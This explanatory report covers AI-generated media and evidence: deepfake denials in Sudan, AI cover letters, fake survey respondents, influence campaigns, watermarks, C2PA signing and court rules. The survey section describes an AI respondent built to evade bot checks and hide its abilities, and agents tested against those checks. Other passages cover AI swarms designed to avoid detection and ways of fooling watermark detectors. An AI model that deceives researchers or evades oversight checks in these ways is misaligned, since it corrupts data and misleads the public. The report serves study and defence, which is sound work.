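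Macron's remark about AI images was not a clear case of the liar's dividend, because it was accurate, if vague, and he did not deny that the rioting and looting were real. The newsletter article *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that an allegation about unnamed images can cast doubt on far more footage than the speaker meant to dispute. It sensibly proposes that officials name the clip, explain how they checked it and correct their mistakes, but it offers no evidence that Macron's remark made anyone stop believing genuine footage.

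### Two denials in Sudan

The civil war between Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, which began in April 2023, provides evidence from outside experiments of how people react to false claims that a recording is AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) studied the most-liked comments on X posts about disputed recordings.

In July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that AI had made a leaked recording of him talking with two other political figures. The recording was authentic. Of 105 comments, 91.4% expressed distrust of his statement and 1.9% expressed trust. The most common objection was that AI could not have produced the recording's overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang. That argument was reasonable in 2023, but it gets weaker every year. Other commenters relied on Ardol's reputation, and a few mocked him as too unimportant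 for anyone to fake.

A different claim about AI was much more successful. Early in the war, army supporters spread the rumour that the leader of the Rapid Support Forces, Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, was dead. When videos of him appeared, they said these were AI-generated, although deepfake detection did not support this. Mohamed cites a survey by the Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports, in which 378 people had seen a video of Hemedti after the rumour began. Only 52.6% of them believed it was real, while the rest distrusted it or weren't sure. People have also spread similar rumours that genuine videos of Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, were AI-generated.

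Ardol's excuse did not work, which suggests that Sudanese viewers had not simply stopped trusting recordings. Mohamed explains the difference between the two cases by motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept claims that fit what one already believes or wants. Many people wanted Hemedti dead, as a punishment or because they hoped his death would end the war, and a third of all those surveyed said news of his death had made them happy. Few people wanted to rescue Ardol's reputation. The source of the claim may also matter. Ardol was obviously defending himself, whereas people heard about Hemedti's death from many people, including well-known politicians.

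The study also covers a fake recording. In March 2024, a news presenter posted a recording that he said was of the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, planning an attack on civilians. Of 106 comments, 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% trusted the post. Only about a tenth of the reasons that commenters gave concerned AI, while more than a third concerned the presenter. Another 16% came from people who seemed to accept the recording and disputed only his interpretation of it, for example by arguing that the army was right to occupy civilian buildings. The high rate of distrust is therefore weak evidence that commenters could detect the fake, and they might well have believed one from someone on their own side.

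Popular comments on X are a poor sample of Sudanese opinion, and commenters don't always say what they believe. The cases are better evidence of the reasons people give than of how common those reasons are.

### Warnings that make people doubt everything

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow tested whether general warnings lower belief in genuine video. In two online experiments, they told some participants about political deepfakes before showing them videos. The warnings made people more likely to think the videos they watched were fake, even when they were real, and did not make them better at spotting manipulated ones.

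*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* found something similar. When the researchers told people that at least one of five videos was a deepfake, 21.6% picked only the fake, about what they would have achieved by choosing one video at random. Everyone else mistook at least one genuine video for a fake.

In the terms used for detection tests, these warnings change people's response bias without improving their sensitivity. Suppose a warning turns the trusting viewer from the earlier example, who calls 50% of fakes and 16% of real pictures fake, into the suspicious one, who calls 69% and 31% fake. If 10 out of 1,000 pictures are fake, the warned viewer will catch about 2 more fakes but reject about 150 more real pictures. If 500 are fake, the viewer will catch 95 more fakes and reject 75 more real pictures, so the warning will do slightly more good than harm.

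People often call real videos fake even without a warning, so where most footage is genuine, more suspicion risks making them reject more of it. A correct warning about one particular video avoids this problem because it gives people no reason to doubt the others. Broader programmes need more care. Mohamed recommends "pre-bunking", which exposes people to small doses of disinformation so that they learn to recognise it, but notes the criticism that it can make people more sceptical in general instead of better at separating true from false.

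### General trust and the value of a good source

Doubting one recording does not necessarily make people distrust the news in general. In the American experiments, a politician's false claim of misinformation had no detectable effect on trust in the media compared with saying nothing. Trust may already have been too low to fall much, since only 23 to 33% of the people who saw no response said they trusted the media. Grohmann and colleagues found no effect on media trust either. Participants who thought the genuine clip was manipulated did trust the media somewhat less (a correlation of −0.20), but people who distrust the media may simply be quicker to suspect a video. Both studies measured the effect of a single statement, and years of such claims could have a larger effect.

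Campante and colleagues ran a field experiment with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, which showed a randomly chosen group of its readers how hard it is to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones. These readers became more worried about misinformation and trusted the news less, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung itself. But they also visited its website and app about 2.5% more each day just after the experiment, and five months later 1.1% more of them were still subscribers.

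A reader can sensibly trust a newspaper less and still read it more. Suppose a reader thinks 98% of the photographs in a newspaper are genuine and 90% of those on social media. After seeing how good the fakes are, the reader lowers these estimates to 95% and 60%. The reader now trusts both sources less, but the newspaper's advantage has grown from 8 points to 35, so checking a story there is more worthwhile than before. These figures are also invented, but they fit the pattern that Campante and colleagues found.

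The effects were small, and the participants already read a newspaper with a strong reputation. Someone who trusts no outlet can't respond to fakes by turning to a more trusted one. Mohamed describes low trust in the media in Sudan and frequent accusations that fact-checkers are biased, so people who doubt a genuine video may not be persuaded when fact-checkers correctly confirm it. Awareness of fakes may therefore lead some people to careful sources and leave others relying only on their own side to tell them what is real.

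## What can written text still show when AI can write it?

People have long treated a letter, a review or a survey answer as evidence about its writer, because producing one took time and often skill. AI has removed most of the need for both. Readers can still check a text's facts and arguments, but good writing is now much weaker evidence of who produced it, how hard they tried or whether they meant it. On one large freelance platform, tailored cover letters lost much of their value to employers once chatbots were widely used. AI can also pass nearly all the standard checks in online surveys, though so far it seems to have contributed to only a small share of answers.

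### How the cost of writing made it informative

Text was never as hard to forge as video, since anyone could type a false account of a flood. But readers could also infer something about a text's writer. A clear essay was evidence of a student's skill, because a ghostwriter was expensive. A letter written for one particular job suggested effort by the applicant, because sending a standard letter was quicker. Thousands of differently worded letters to a minister suggested that thousands of people shared an opinion, because one person could hardly have written them all.

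The economist Michael Spence described the general mechanism in 1973. A costly action can reveal a hidden quality if it costs less for people who have the quality. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the applicants for a job worth $250 to them are able. A tailored letter takes an able applicant $10 worth of time and anyone else $40. It raises the chance of getting the job by 10 percentage points, which is worth $25, so only able applicants write one and the employer can tell who is able.

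If AI cuts both costs to zero, everyone sends a tailored letter. Half of the letters then come from able applicants, the same share as in the whole pool, so the likelihood ratio is 1. But the letters stop separating the two groups well before costs reach zero. If AI only halves the costs, to $5 and $20, the less able applicants already gain by writing, even though a letter still costs them four times as much as it costs able applicants.

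### Cover letters on a freelance platform

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com from January 2021 to July 2024. They used an AI model to score how closely applications addressed the particular job. From the platform's click records, they worked out how long workers took to apply after opening the job post.

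Before ChatGPT's release, raising an application's score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Workers spent only about a minute and a half on an application on average, but those who spent longer tended to score higher, and higher scores predicted that the worker would complete the job.

After LLMs spread, employers' willingness to pay more for workers who sent tailored applications fell sharply. An application's score for tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker, if hired, would finish the job. Among applications written with the job platform's own AI tool, workers had spent less time on the ones that scored higher.

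To estimate what this loss could do to hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a mathematical model of the market before LLMs. They estimated that application scores accounted for about 30% of the variation in workers' ability (a correlation of 0.55), while reputation and other characteristics that employers could see accounted for only about 3%. They then simulated the same market with applications that gave no information about ability. The most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to have higher costs, so they lost out when applicants could compete only on price and reputation. Average wages fell by 5%, but employers were hardly worse off because they paid less for the weaker work.

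The simulation assumes that letters become worthless and that employers find nothing to replace them. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), another study of Freelancer, found that employers began to rely more on workers' past jobs on the platform. It found no effect on overall hiring rates or wages over six months. That casts some doubt on the simulated fall in wages, but not on the change in who gets hired, since employers could hire as many people at the same wages and still choose worse workers. Past jobs also can't help people who haven't yet been hired on the platform, who sent about a fifth of the applications in Galdin and Silbert's later data.

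### Survey answers

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI survey respondent around OpenAI's o4-mini. The model answered as an invented person with a particular age, income, education and home state, and it kept a record of its earlier answers to stay consistent. It typed one key at a time and made occasional typos. It made ten mistakes in 6,000 trials of attention checks, the questions researchers use to catch bots and careless respondents. To hide abilities that would have given it away, it also declined 97.7% of requests for things few people can do, such as writing code in an old programming language.

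With a short extra instruction, the AI favoured one party throughout a survey while still reporting its invented person's party loyalty. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake respondents like this could have changed which candidate led in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The numbers are small because the leads were small. In a poll of 1,600 people, a one-point lead is 16 people, so 17 extra answers for the other candidate would reverse it. A lead that small is within the margin of error anyway. Giving the other candidate a lead outside the margin would have taken 55 to 97 fake respondents, or about 3 to 6% of an average sample.

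A forger would also have to get the AI into a survey's sample. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues object in *Reply to Westwood* (2026) that passing one survey is much easier than lasting in a survey company's panel, where the company can track a member's devices and behaviour across many surveys. One co-author works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it. Westwood thinks polls that contact people through random phone numbers or postal addresses are probably immune.

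Few survey answers seem to come from AI so far. Andrew Gordon of Prolific and his colleagues found likely non-human text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The exception was Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where about 16% of 400 responses contained such text. The suspicious answers were much worse than those of the chatbots the team tested, so they probably came from older, simpler bots. Westwood notes that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders examine its detection tool.

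Real participants can also ask a chatbot for answers. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their Prolific records. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, and the rate did not detectably rise. Five percent of the participants accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. This is mildly reassuring about the persuasion experiments that recruited people through Prolific, although most of the 408 also used other AI services, which the researchers could not observe.

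The type of help is more worrying than the amount, because more than half of the assisted submissions included a chatbot's answer to a question about the participant's attitudes, preferences or other personal matters. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 where the instructions clearly banned AI.

The low rates may not last. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents (programs that can operate a web browser by themselves) each complete a survey 40 times. Three used free software on the researchers' own computer and cost only electricity to run. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check caught them all. The agents' answers to open-ended questions differed most from people's, so written text can still help expose an AI when researchers have many answers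 to compare. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) also found telltale patterns across a respondent's full set of answers.

Someone who wants to mislead the public can invent a poll without surveying anyone. eNCA's *'Fake' pollsters hit US midterms* (2026) reports that Wedgewood Polls, a supposed polling firm, admitted in October 2026 that it had invented most of its data. The New York Times had included 15 of the firm's surveys in a database. Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, said that donations dried up after one of those surveys put her support in single digits.

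### Counterfeit agreement

Agreement among many people is strong evidence only if they reached their views independently. Suppose a favourable review is 1.5 times as likely for a good restaurant as for a bad one. Ten independent favourable reviews are then about 58 times as likely for a good restaurant. If the owner had an AI write all ten, they would be just as likely for a bad restaurant as for a good one, so they are not evidence of quality.

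Readers can't reliably tell AI-generated reviews from genuine ones. In a study that Ramos cites, 151 consumers distinguished between the two kinds of restaurant review with 53.2% accuracy. In another study, 565 people judged whether social media accounts belonged to humans or bots, and they did about as well as if they had guessed. Neither result shows how many reviews or accounts are fake.

Public consultations have the same weakness, and forgers exploited it before modern chatbots existed. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the roughly 22 million comments were fake. AI now makes it easy to give each fake comment its own wording. Officials can still use a comment that raises a new fact or objection, whoever or whatever wrote it, but they learn very little from counting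 the comments on each side.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that AI could fake agreement across whole social networks. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals in varied words, and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. A swarm could join many separate communities and make one opinion look popular in all of them. Older detection methods identify fake accounts by their suspiciously similar behavior, so varied wording and posting times would help a swarm avoid detection.

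The researchers present these harms as conditional projections, but some of the components are already in use. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes Russian and Iranian campaigns that used invented journalists and a sham think tank. The Iranian campaign also used mass commenting. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, The New York Times, September 2026) reports that hundreds of AI agents opened networks of fake accounts and posted through them with minimal human involvement. The article, which draws on American officials and security researchers, describes the campaigns as crude.

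A month later, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, still saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect people and AI to run such campaigns together first, with people supplying local knowledge and strategy. The two views are compatible, because agents can open accounts and post even if they can't adapt a long campaign to its audience.

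Fake agreement can also only persuade people who see it. Only 1% of users saw 70% of the content from Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. In one batch of AI-written posts described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), some got tens of thousands of views and others almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them seemed to matter more than the use of AI. DiResta (2026) concludes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains uncertain.

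### Detecting AI text and accusing the innocent

People are even worse at recognising AI text than AI pictures or voices. Only 2 of the 24 results on text in Ramos's review were clearly better than guessing. Average accuracy was 58% in studies of texts that readers use to judge a writer's ability, such as essays and personal statements. But two people who rated applications to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Experience may help, but two raters are too few to show how much.

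Lecturers who trust their instincts risk accusing many honest students. In one study, 63 lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic passages but wrongly attributed 36% of human-written ones to AI. They were only about 1.6 times as likely to suspect an AI-written passage as a human-written one. If one student in ten had used AI, a lecturer's suspicion would raise the chance that a particular student had done so from 10% to about 15%. The AI detectors in that study were also only slightly better than chance.

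Other detectors have done much better in their developers' tests. Prolific's tool flagged all 125 surveys that AI had completed and none of the 124 that people had completed. But a tool that makes no errors in 124 cases could still have a false alarm rate of about 2.4%. At that rate, a tool that caught all 100 AI-completed surveys in a batch of 10,000 would also flag about 240 that people had completed. Sehgal and colleagues note that detection tools also disagree markedly with one another.

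If human writing is mistaken for AI writing, a survey participant might lose a small payment, but a student could lose a degree. The finished essay can't prove that the student wrote it, because an AI could have written the same words. Saved drafts or a conversation about the essay would be better evidence. False accusations can also be deliberate. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that people may discredit real opponents by calling them bots, which is a written version of the liar's dividend.

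### Replacing what writing used to show

Interviews and supervised tests can replace some of the lost evidence, but they take longer than reading. After ChatGPT's release, the average job in Galdin and Silbert's data drew 63 applications, up from 29. Interviewing every applicant for 15 minutes would take nearly 16 hours, for a job that paid about $108. Interviewing only people with a good record saves time but shuts out newcomers. Meeting in person makes it harder to use AI secretly, but it excludes people who live far away and is difficult for some disabled people and carers. It would also defeat the purpose of an online market in which about a third of the employers are in the United States and India has more workers than any other country.

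Verifying identity makes it harder for one operator to pose as many people. *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025), by the survey company Verasight, recommends checks that include a phone number from an American carrier, a match with public records and a consistent location. Such checks could exclude recent immigrants, people without stable housing and anyone who can't safely give their name. They also don't show who wrote an answer. The participants who used ChatGPT on Prolific were real people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people buy and sell Mechanical Turk worker accounts.

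A deposit can restore the difference in cost that made letters informative. In the earlier example, suppose applicants put down $50 and lose it if they fail a short supervised test. If able applicants fail 10% of the time and others fail 60% of the time, applying costs able applicants $5 on average and others $30. Since applicants stand to gain $25, only the able ones should apply. A flat fee would not separate the two groups, because it costs both the same. Both a deposit and a fee keep out able people who don't have the money to spare.

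Written applications excluded people too. Ramos points out that they favoured applicants who could pay for professional editing, and that AI now offers similar help to poorer applicants and people writing in a second language. He argues that selectors should value a personal statement only for the information in it that they can verify. If a nurse writes that she ran a hospital ward for two years, an employer can call the hospital to check, even if a chatbot polished the sentence.

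## Can watermarks, signed recordings and rules of evidence restore trust?

Watermarks and digital signatures can restore trust in some files, but only if the tools used to make those files add them. A detected watermark is strong evidence that AI made or edited a file. A valid signature shows which device or organisation a file came from, unless someone has misused the key. Neither helps much with an unmarked video of unknown origin, and social media platforms often fail to display the signals a file carries. To check an unmarked video, courts and newsrooms still ask who filmed it and look for independent evidence that the event happened.

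### How a watermark works

A watermark is a hidden signal that software can recognise. Google's SynthID had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the version for pictures works. After a generator finishes a picture, a neural network called the encoder makes changes too subtle for people to notice. A second network, the decoder, can later score how likely any picture is to contain the mark. If the score passes a set threshold, the software reports a watermark.

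Developers train the two networks together. They look for an encoder f and a decoder g that minimise the average of

error(g(t(f(x))), "marked") + error(g(t(x)), "unmarked"), while d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is a picture, f(x) is its marked copy, and t is a random everyday edit, such as cropping or compression. The first error is high when the decoder misses a mark, and the second when it reports one that isn't there. The last part limits d, the visible difference between the picture and its marked copy, to a small amount ε. Because training includes the edits, the encoder learns to make marks that survive them. A larger ε would allow a more durable mark, but people might see it. The mark can also carry a number, for example to identify the model that made the picture, but a longer number is harder to hide.

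The threshold determines how often the decoder misses marked pictures and how often it flags unmarked ones. In Google's own tests, a version of SynthID for partner companies detected 99.72% of marked pictures under worst-case edits and wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked ones. A positive result was therefore about 1,000 times as likely for a marked picture as for an unmarked one.

Since October 2026, anyone signed in to Google's website has been able to check a file for a SynthID watermark. OpenAI has a similar tool for its own output. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) describes how fact-checkers used it on a video posted on X. They uploaded a single still, and the tool found the watermark, which had survived both the posting and the extraction of the still.

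### How a camera signs a recording

A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that states how it was made and edited. The main standard, C2PA, comes from a coalition of companies that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. When a photographer takes a picture with a C2PA camera, the camera goes through these steps, as C2PA's *Content Credentials* explains:

1. It writes statements about the picture, such as the camera model, and adds a small copy of the image.
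2. It calculates a hash, a short code that would come out differently if the picture changed.
3. It lists the statements and the hash in a "claim", and signs the claim with a secret key.
4. It embeds the whole record in the picture file.

Anyone can then check the file with free software. The software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record to check whether the picture has changed. It also verifies the signature using a certificate that links the key to its owner. If someone has rewritten the record without the key, the signature check fails.

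Editing adds to the record. In an example from C2PA's guidance, a newspaper editor opens a signed photograph, crops it and darkens its edges. The edited file gets a new record that lists the original photograph as its parent and includes both changes, so readers can learn that the newspaper cropped the picture.

So far, few cameras sign their pictures. In May 2026, Canon (2026) announced a signing system for news organisations that initially supported two of its models.

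### What the signals prove

| Result of a check | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark found | AI made or edited the file | How much AI changed, and whether the event happened |
| No watermark found | Nobody used a tool that adds this watermark, or the mark is gone | Whether another AI tool made the file |
| Valid signature | The holder of a particular key signed the file, and its protected parts have not changed since | Whether the signer is honest and the scene was real |
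| No signature | Nobody signed the file, or the record is gone | Where the file came from |

A camera that signs its pictures will sign one of actors pretending to be wounded as well as one of real casualties. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a signature can't certify that the statements in a record are true. The record also contains only what someone entered in it, according to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026). Viewers still have to decide whether to trust the signer, but a signature helps by making it harder for a stranger to pass off a video as a news agency's work.

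A watermark can also mislead. Google's checking site reports that a file was "edited or generated", so a genuine photograph that someone has sharpened with an AI tool may test positive. Someone could also discredit a genuine video by deliberately editing it with AI. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), calls such tricks reversal attacks and recommends using the watermark to store a number that leads to a copy of the signed record. The record could then show viewers that AI had changed only the sky, for example.

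### Missing and removed watermarks

An encoder separate from the generator adds the SynthID watermark, so anyone who runs a generator on their own computer can leave it out. Anyone can download LTX 2.3, the model that made some of the clips that viewers could not tell from real ones. Google's public checking site recognises marks from only four companies: Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) tested the signals in files from many generators. Pictures from Grok and Adobe Firefly had C2PA data but no SynthID mark, and a picture from Meta had only unsigned data that identified it as AI-made.

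Suppose 70% of fakes carry a watermark that a tool can detect. If a video has an even chance of being fake and the tool finds no watermark, the chance that the video is real rises to about 77%. But a forger planning a serious deception will choose a generator that adds no watermark, so the lack of one in that forger's video is almost no evidence that the video is real. Watermarks are therefore most useful against careless deception, such as funny or touching clips that people share without knowing that AI made them.

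Forgers can also try to remove a mark. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. A public checking tool makes attacks easier, because a forger can alter a file repeatedly until the tool stops finding the mark. Google slows this down by limiting daily checks on its site and banning automated ones. In August 2026, the news site Indicator looked for detectors from 13 AI companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one.

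A signed record is much easier to remove than a watermark, since a screenshot of a picture doesn't include the record. C2PA acknowledges that its design offers no protection against complete removal of the record. OpenAI puts both in its images because the record contains more information and the watermark is more likely to survive.

### What platforms do with the signals

Most people will never upload a file to a checking site, so they depend on platforms to read the signals and display a label. For an audit published in October 2025, Indicator posted 516 AI-generated items on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. In March 2026, Indicator tested the same platforms with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools and again found the labelling inconsistent.

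Some of the labels were missing because platforms had not looked for the right signal. According to IPTC, which maintains a metadata standard for news photographs, Meta's generator uses this standard to mark its pictures as AI-made. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of these pictures. LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not because they weren't reading that part of the file, a problem platforms could fix fairly easily. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) notes that platforms may also destroy a record when they compress an uploaded file.

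TikTok has labelled more than three billion videos, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*, but that number doesn't show how many it missed unless we also know how many AI videos people posted. A witness whose genuine video is labelled as AI by mistake may have no way to correct it. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found three platforms that stress that users cannot remove an AI label, and only one of them offers an appeal.

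### Misused keys and altered records

A signature is reliable only if the key used to make it is well protected. Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera in August 2025. Within weeks, the photographer Adam Horshack had used a flaw in its multiple exposure mode to make the camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. Nikon suspended the service and said it would cancel the certificates it had issued. But according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), this did not solve the problem, because checking tools did not look for cancelled certificates by default.

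Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that the problem remained after Nikon revoked the camera's certificate. One approved tool reported the signature on a picture like Horshack's as valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. The researchers could also replace the timestamp on a signed picture without detection. They were able to change the location on a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro as well, because the phone stores it outside the protected part of the file.

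Signed records can also stop passing verification as they age. C2PA's specification describes a camera's record as valid indefinitely, but an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later, although nobody had altered the file. American law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence yet. Most of the flaws they found have known remedies, such as requiring tools to check for cancelled certificates, and Google and the C2PA coalition have adopted some of their suggestions. Even now, forging a signature takes much more skill than making an unsigned fake. Horshack, for example, needed two cameras and detailed knowledge of Nikon's file format. A valid signature is still useful evidence, but it should not be the only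 basis for deciding an important question.

Young and colleagues also warn that an ordinary camera without an internet connection can't provide a highly trustworthy record. They want manufacturers to keep keys in a protected part of the hardware. Newer versions of the standard let a certificate include the device's security level, and checking tools could show that level to viewers.

### When a signature is missing

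A missing signature is weak evidence of fakery as long as most genuine recordings don't have one either. Suppose forgers never manage to sign their fakes, and 2% of genuine videos reach viewers with a signature. Then all fakes and 98% of genuine videos are unsigned, so the likelihood ratio in favour of fakery is only 1.02. A viewer who thought a video was 50% likely to be fake should raise that to 50.5% after learning that it is unsigned.

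If 95% of genuine videos arrived with a signature, the ratio would be 20 and the chance would rise to 95%. Cameras would have to sign the videos, and platforms would have to preserve the signatures. If cameras signed 95% of genuine videos but platforms kept only a third of the signatures, the ratio would be about 1.5.

If nearly every genuine video were signed, an unsigned one would look suspicious, even if the person who filmed it couldn't safely sign it. Someone who films soldiers beating a prisoner, for example, may fear that the signed record will lead back to their phone or reveal where they were standing. C2PA lets people remove sensitive details such as location, but Golaszewski and colleagues used the same feature to insert a false location. They propose extra signatures that would allow removal while preventing this kind of forgery. Older phones and screenshots will also remain a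 source of unsigned files for years, so viewers will need other ways to assess them.

### How labels affect readers

Labeling a message as AI-made may not reduce its influence. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved.

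Readers have less need of a label on an AI-written argument, because a good reason to change a policy is equally good whoever writes it. A label on a fake video should matter much more, because a fake is not evidence of what it shows. Even so, many people who accepted warnings that a confession was fake still relied on it.

Labeling some items can also change how people judge the unlabeled ones. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues attached warnings to some false news headlines. Participants then rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate than a control group did, presumably because they assumed that someone had checked them. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, which made it clear that unmarked headlines had not been checked.

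These were warnings about false news, and AI labels may work differently. But if people make the same assumption, a platform that labels a third of its AI content could make the other two thirds more believable. The same research suggests that labeling signed recordings as well as AI content could help, because viewers could then see that the origin of everything else is unknown.

### Labelling laws

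The European Union, California and China all have laws on marking AI content. The table shows their main requirements.

| Law | Companies that provide generators | Others | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Mark output so that software can detect it | Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose this | August 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Put hidden information in pictures, video and audio; offer a visible label and a free checking tool | Large platforms must show provenance data; makers of cameras and phones must offer to record it | August 2026 for generators, 2027 for platforms, 2028 for new devices |
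| China's labelling measures | Add visible labels and hidden metadata | Platforms must check for the metadata and label posts | September 2025 |

Companies that break the European rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of global revenue, Compare the Cloud reports. The European Commission had proposed giving generators already on the market more time to add the hidden marks. Under the first draft of the EU's voluntary code on marking, from December 2025, companies would combine signed metadata with a watermark because no single method was good enough.

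China's rules come closest to accounting for uncertainty. A platform labels a post as AI-made if it finds the hidden metadata, as possibly AI-made if the user's statement is the only evidence, and as suspected AI if it finds other traces. This gives viewers more information than a single label, although a "suspected" label on a genuine video could help someone who wants to claim the video is fake.

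The duties California places on platforms could have the largest effect on what viewers see, because they address the failure Indicator found, in which a platform doesn't show the signal a file carries. California's law on generators covers only those with more than a million monthly users, and the EU's duty to disclose deepfakes exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. None of these laws will get an anonymous forger to add a mark, but they can raise the share of ordinary AI content that has one, which should reduce accidental deception.

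### Recordings in court

American courts set a low bar for showing a jury a recording. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering a recording needs enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. A witness can testify that a video shows the accident as she saw it, or a technician can explain how a shop's security system stores footage. A witness can also identify a voice they know, which is riskier now that listeners often mistake a cloned voice for the real speaker. The other side can challenge this evidence, and the jury decides how much weight to give the recording.

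In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in California, the plaintiffs submitted a video that appeared to show a real witness giving evidence. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed the monotone voice and repeated facial expressions, concluded that the video was a deepfake, and dismissed the case in September 2025. Tan and colleagues describe this as one of the earliest documented cases of its kind. The fake was crude, and a judge may not notice a better one, since both people and software did poorly at detecting fakes from newer generators. But a person who submits a fake in court must do so under their own name and may lose the whole case, while someone posting anonymously online risks very little.

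Lawyers have also tried to cast doubt on genuine recordings. In a lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash, the victim's family cited recorded statements by Elon Musk about the car's self-driving features. Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that the statements were authentic, arguing that Musk was a frequent target of deepfakes. In 2023, the judge called the argument "deeply troubling" and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions about the statements under oath. Unlike social media platforms, courts can make a person who suggests a recording is fake say under oath whether the words are theirs.

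The committee that advises on the federal rules of evidence has considered two changes. One, proposed Rule 707, concerns evidence that a party openly presents as a machine's output, such as a program's estimate of a car's speed. If no expert testifies about it, the evidence would have to meet the same standards of reliability as an expert's testimony. The rule would do little about deepfakes, because people who submit them don't admit that a machine made them.

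Under draft Rule 901(c), a party claiming that an item is an AI fake would first have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than the present one. A party couldn't force an expensive inquiry merely by mentioning AI, but someone who can't afford an expert might fail at the first step even when the recording is fake.

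The committee invited public comments on Rule 707 from August 2025 to February 2026 and held Rule 901(c) in reserve in case courts needed it. Neither rule was in force in December 2026, and under the normal timetable Rule 707 could not take effect before December 2027.

This problem is harder for the International Criminal Court, because its evidence often comes from war zones and may have passed through several phones and platforms. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) proposes a three-stage procedure. The party offering a recording would first give basic evidence of where it came from. Anyone who objects that it may be AI-made would need to give a specific reason. The judges would then decide how much further checking to order, based on that reason and the importance of the recording.

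Under this proposal, a commander could not trigger a full investigation just by saying that a video of him "could be AI". He would have to give a specific reason, such as that the soldiers in it wear badges the army introduced a year after the video was supposedly filmed. The court's statute forbids it from requiring the accused to disprove the evidence, so Dashti stresses that the commander would only have to explain his doubt. The prosecution would still have to prove his guilt.

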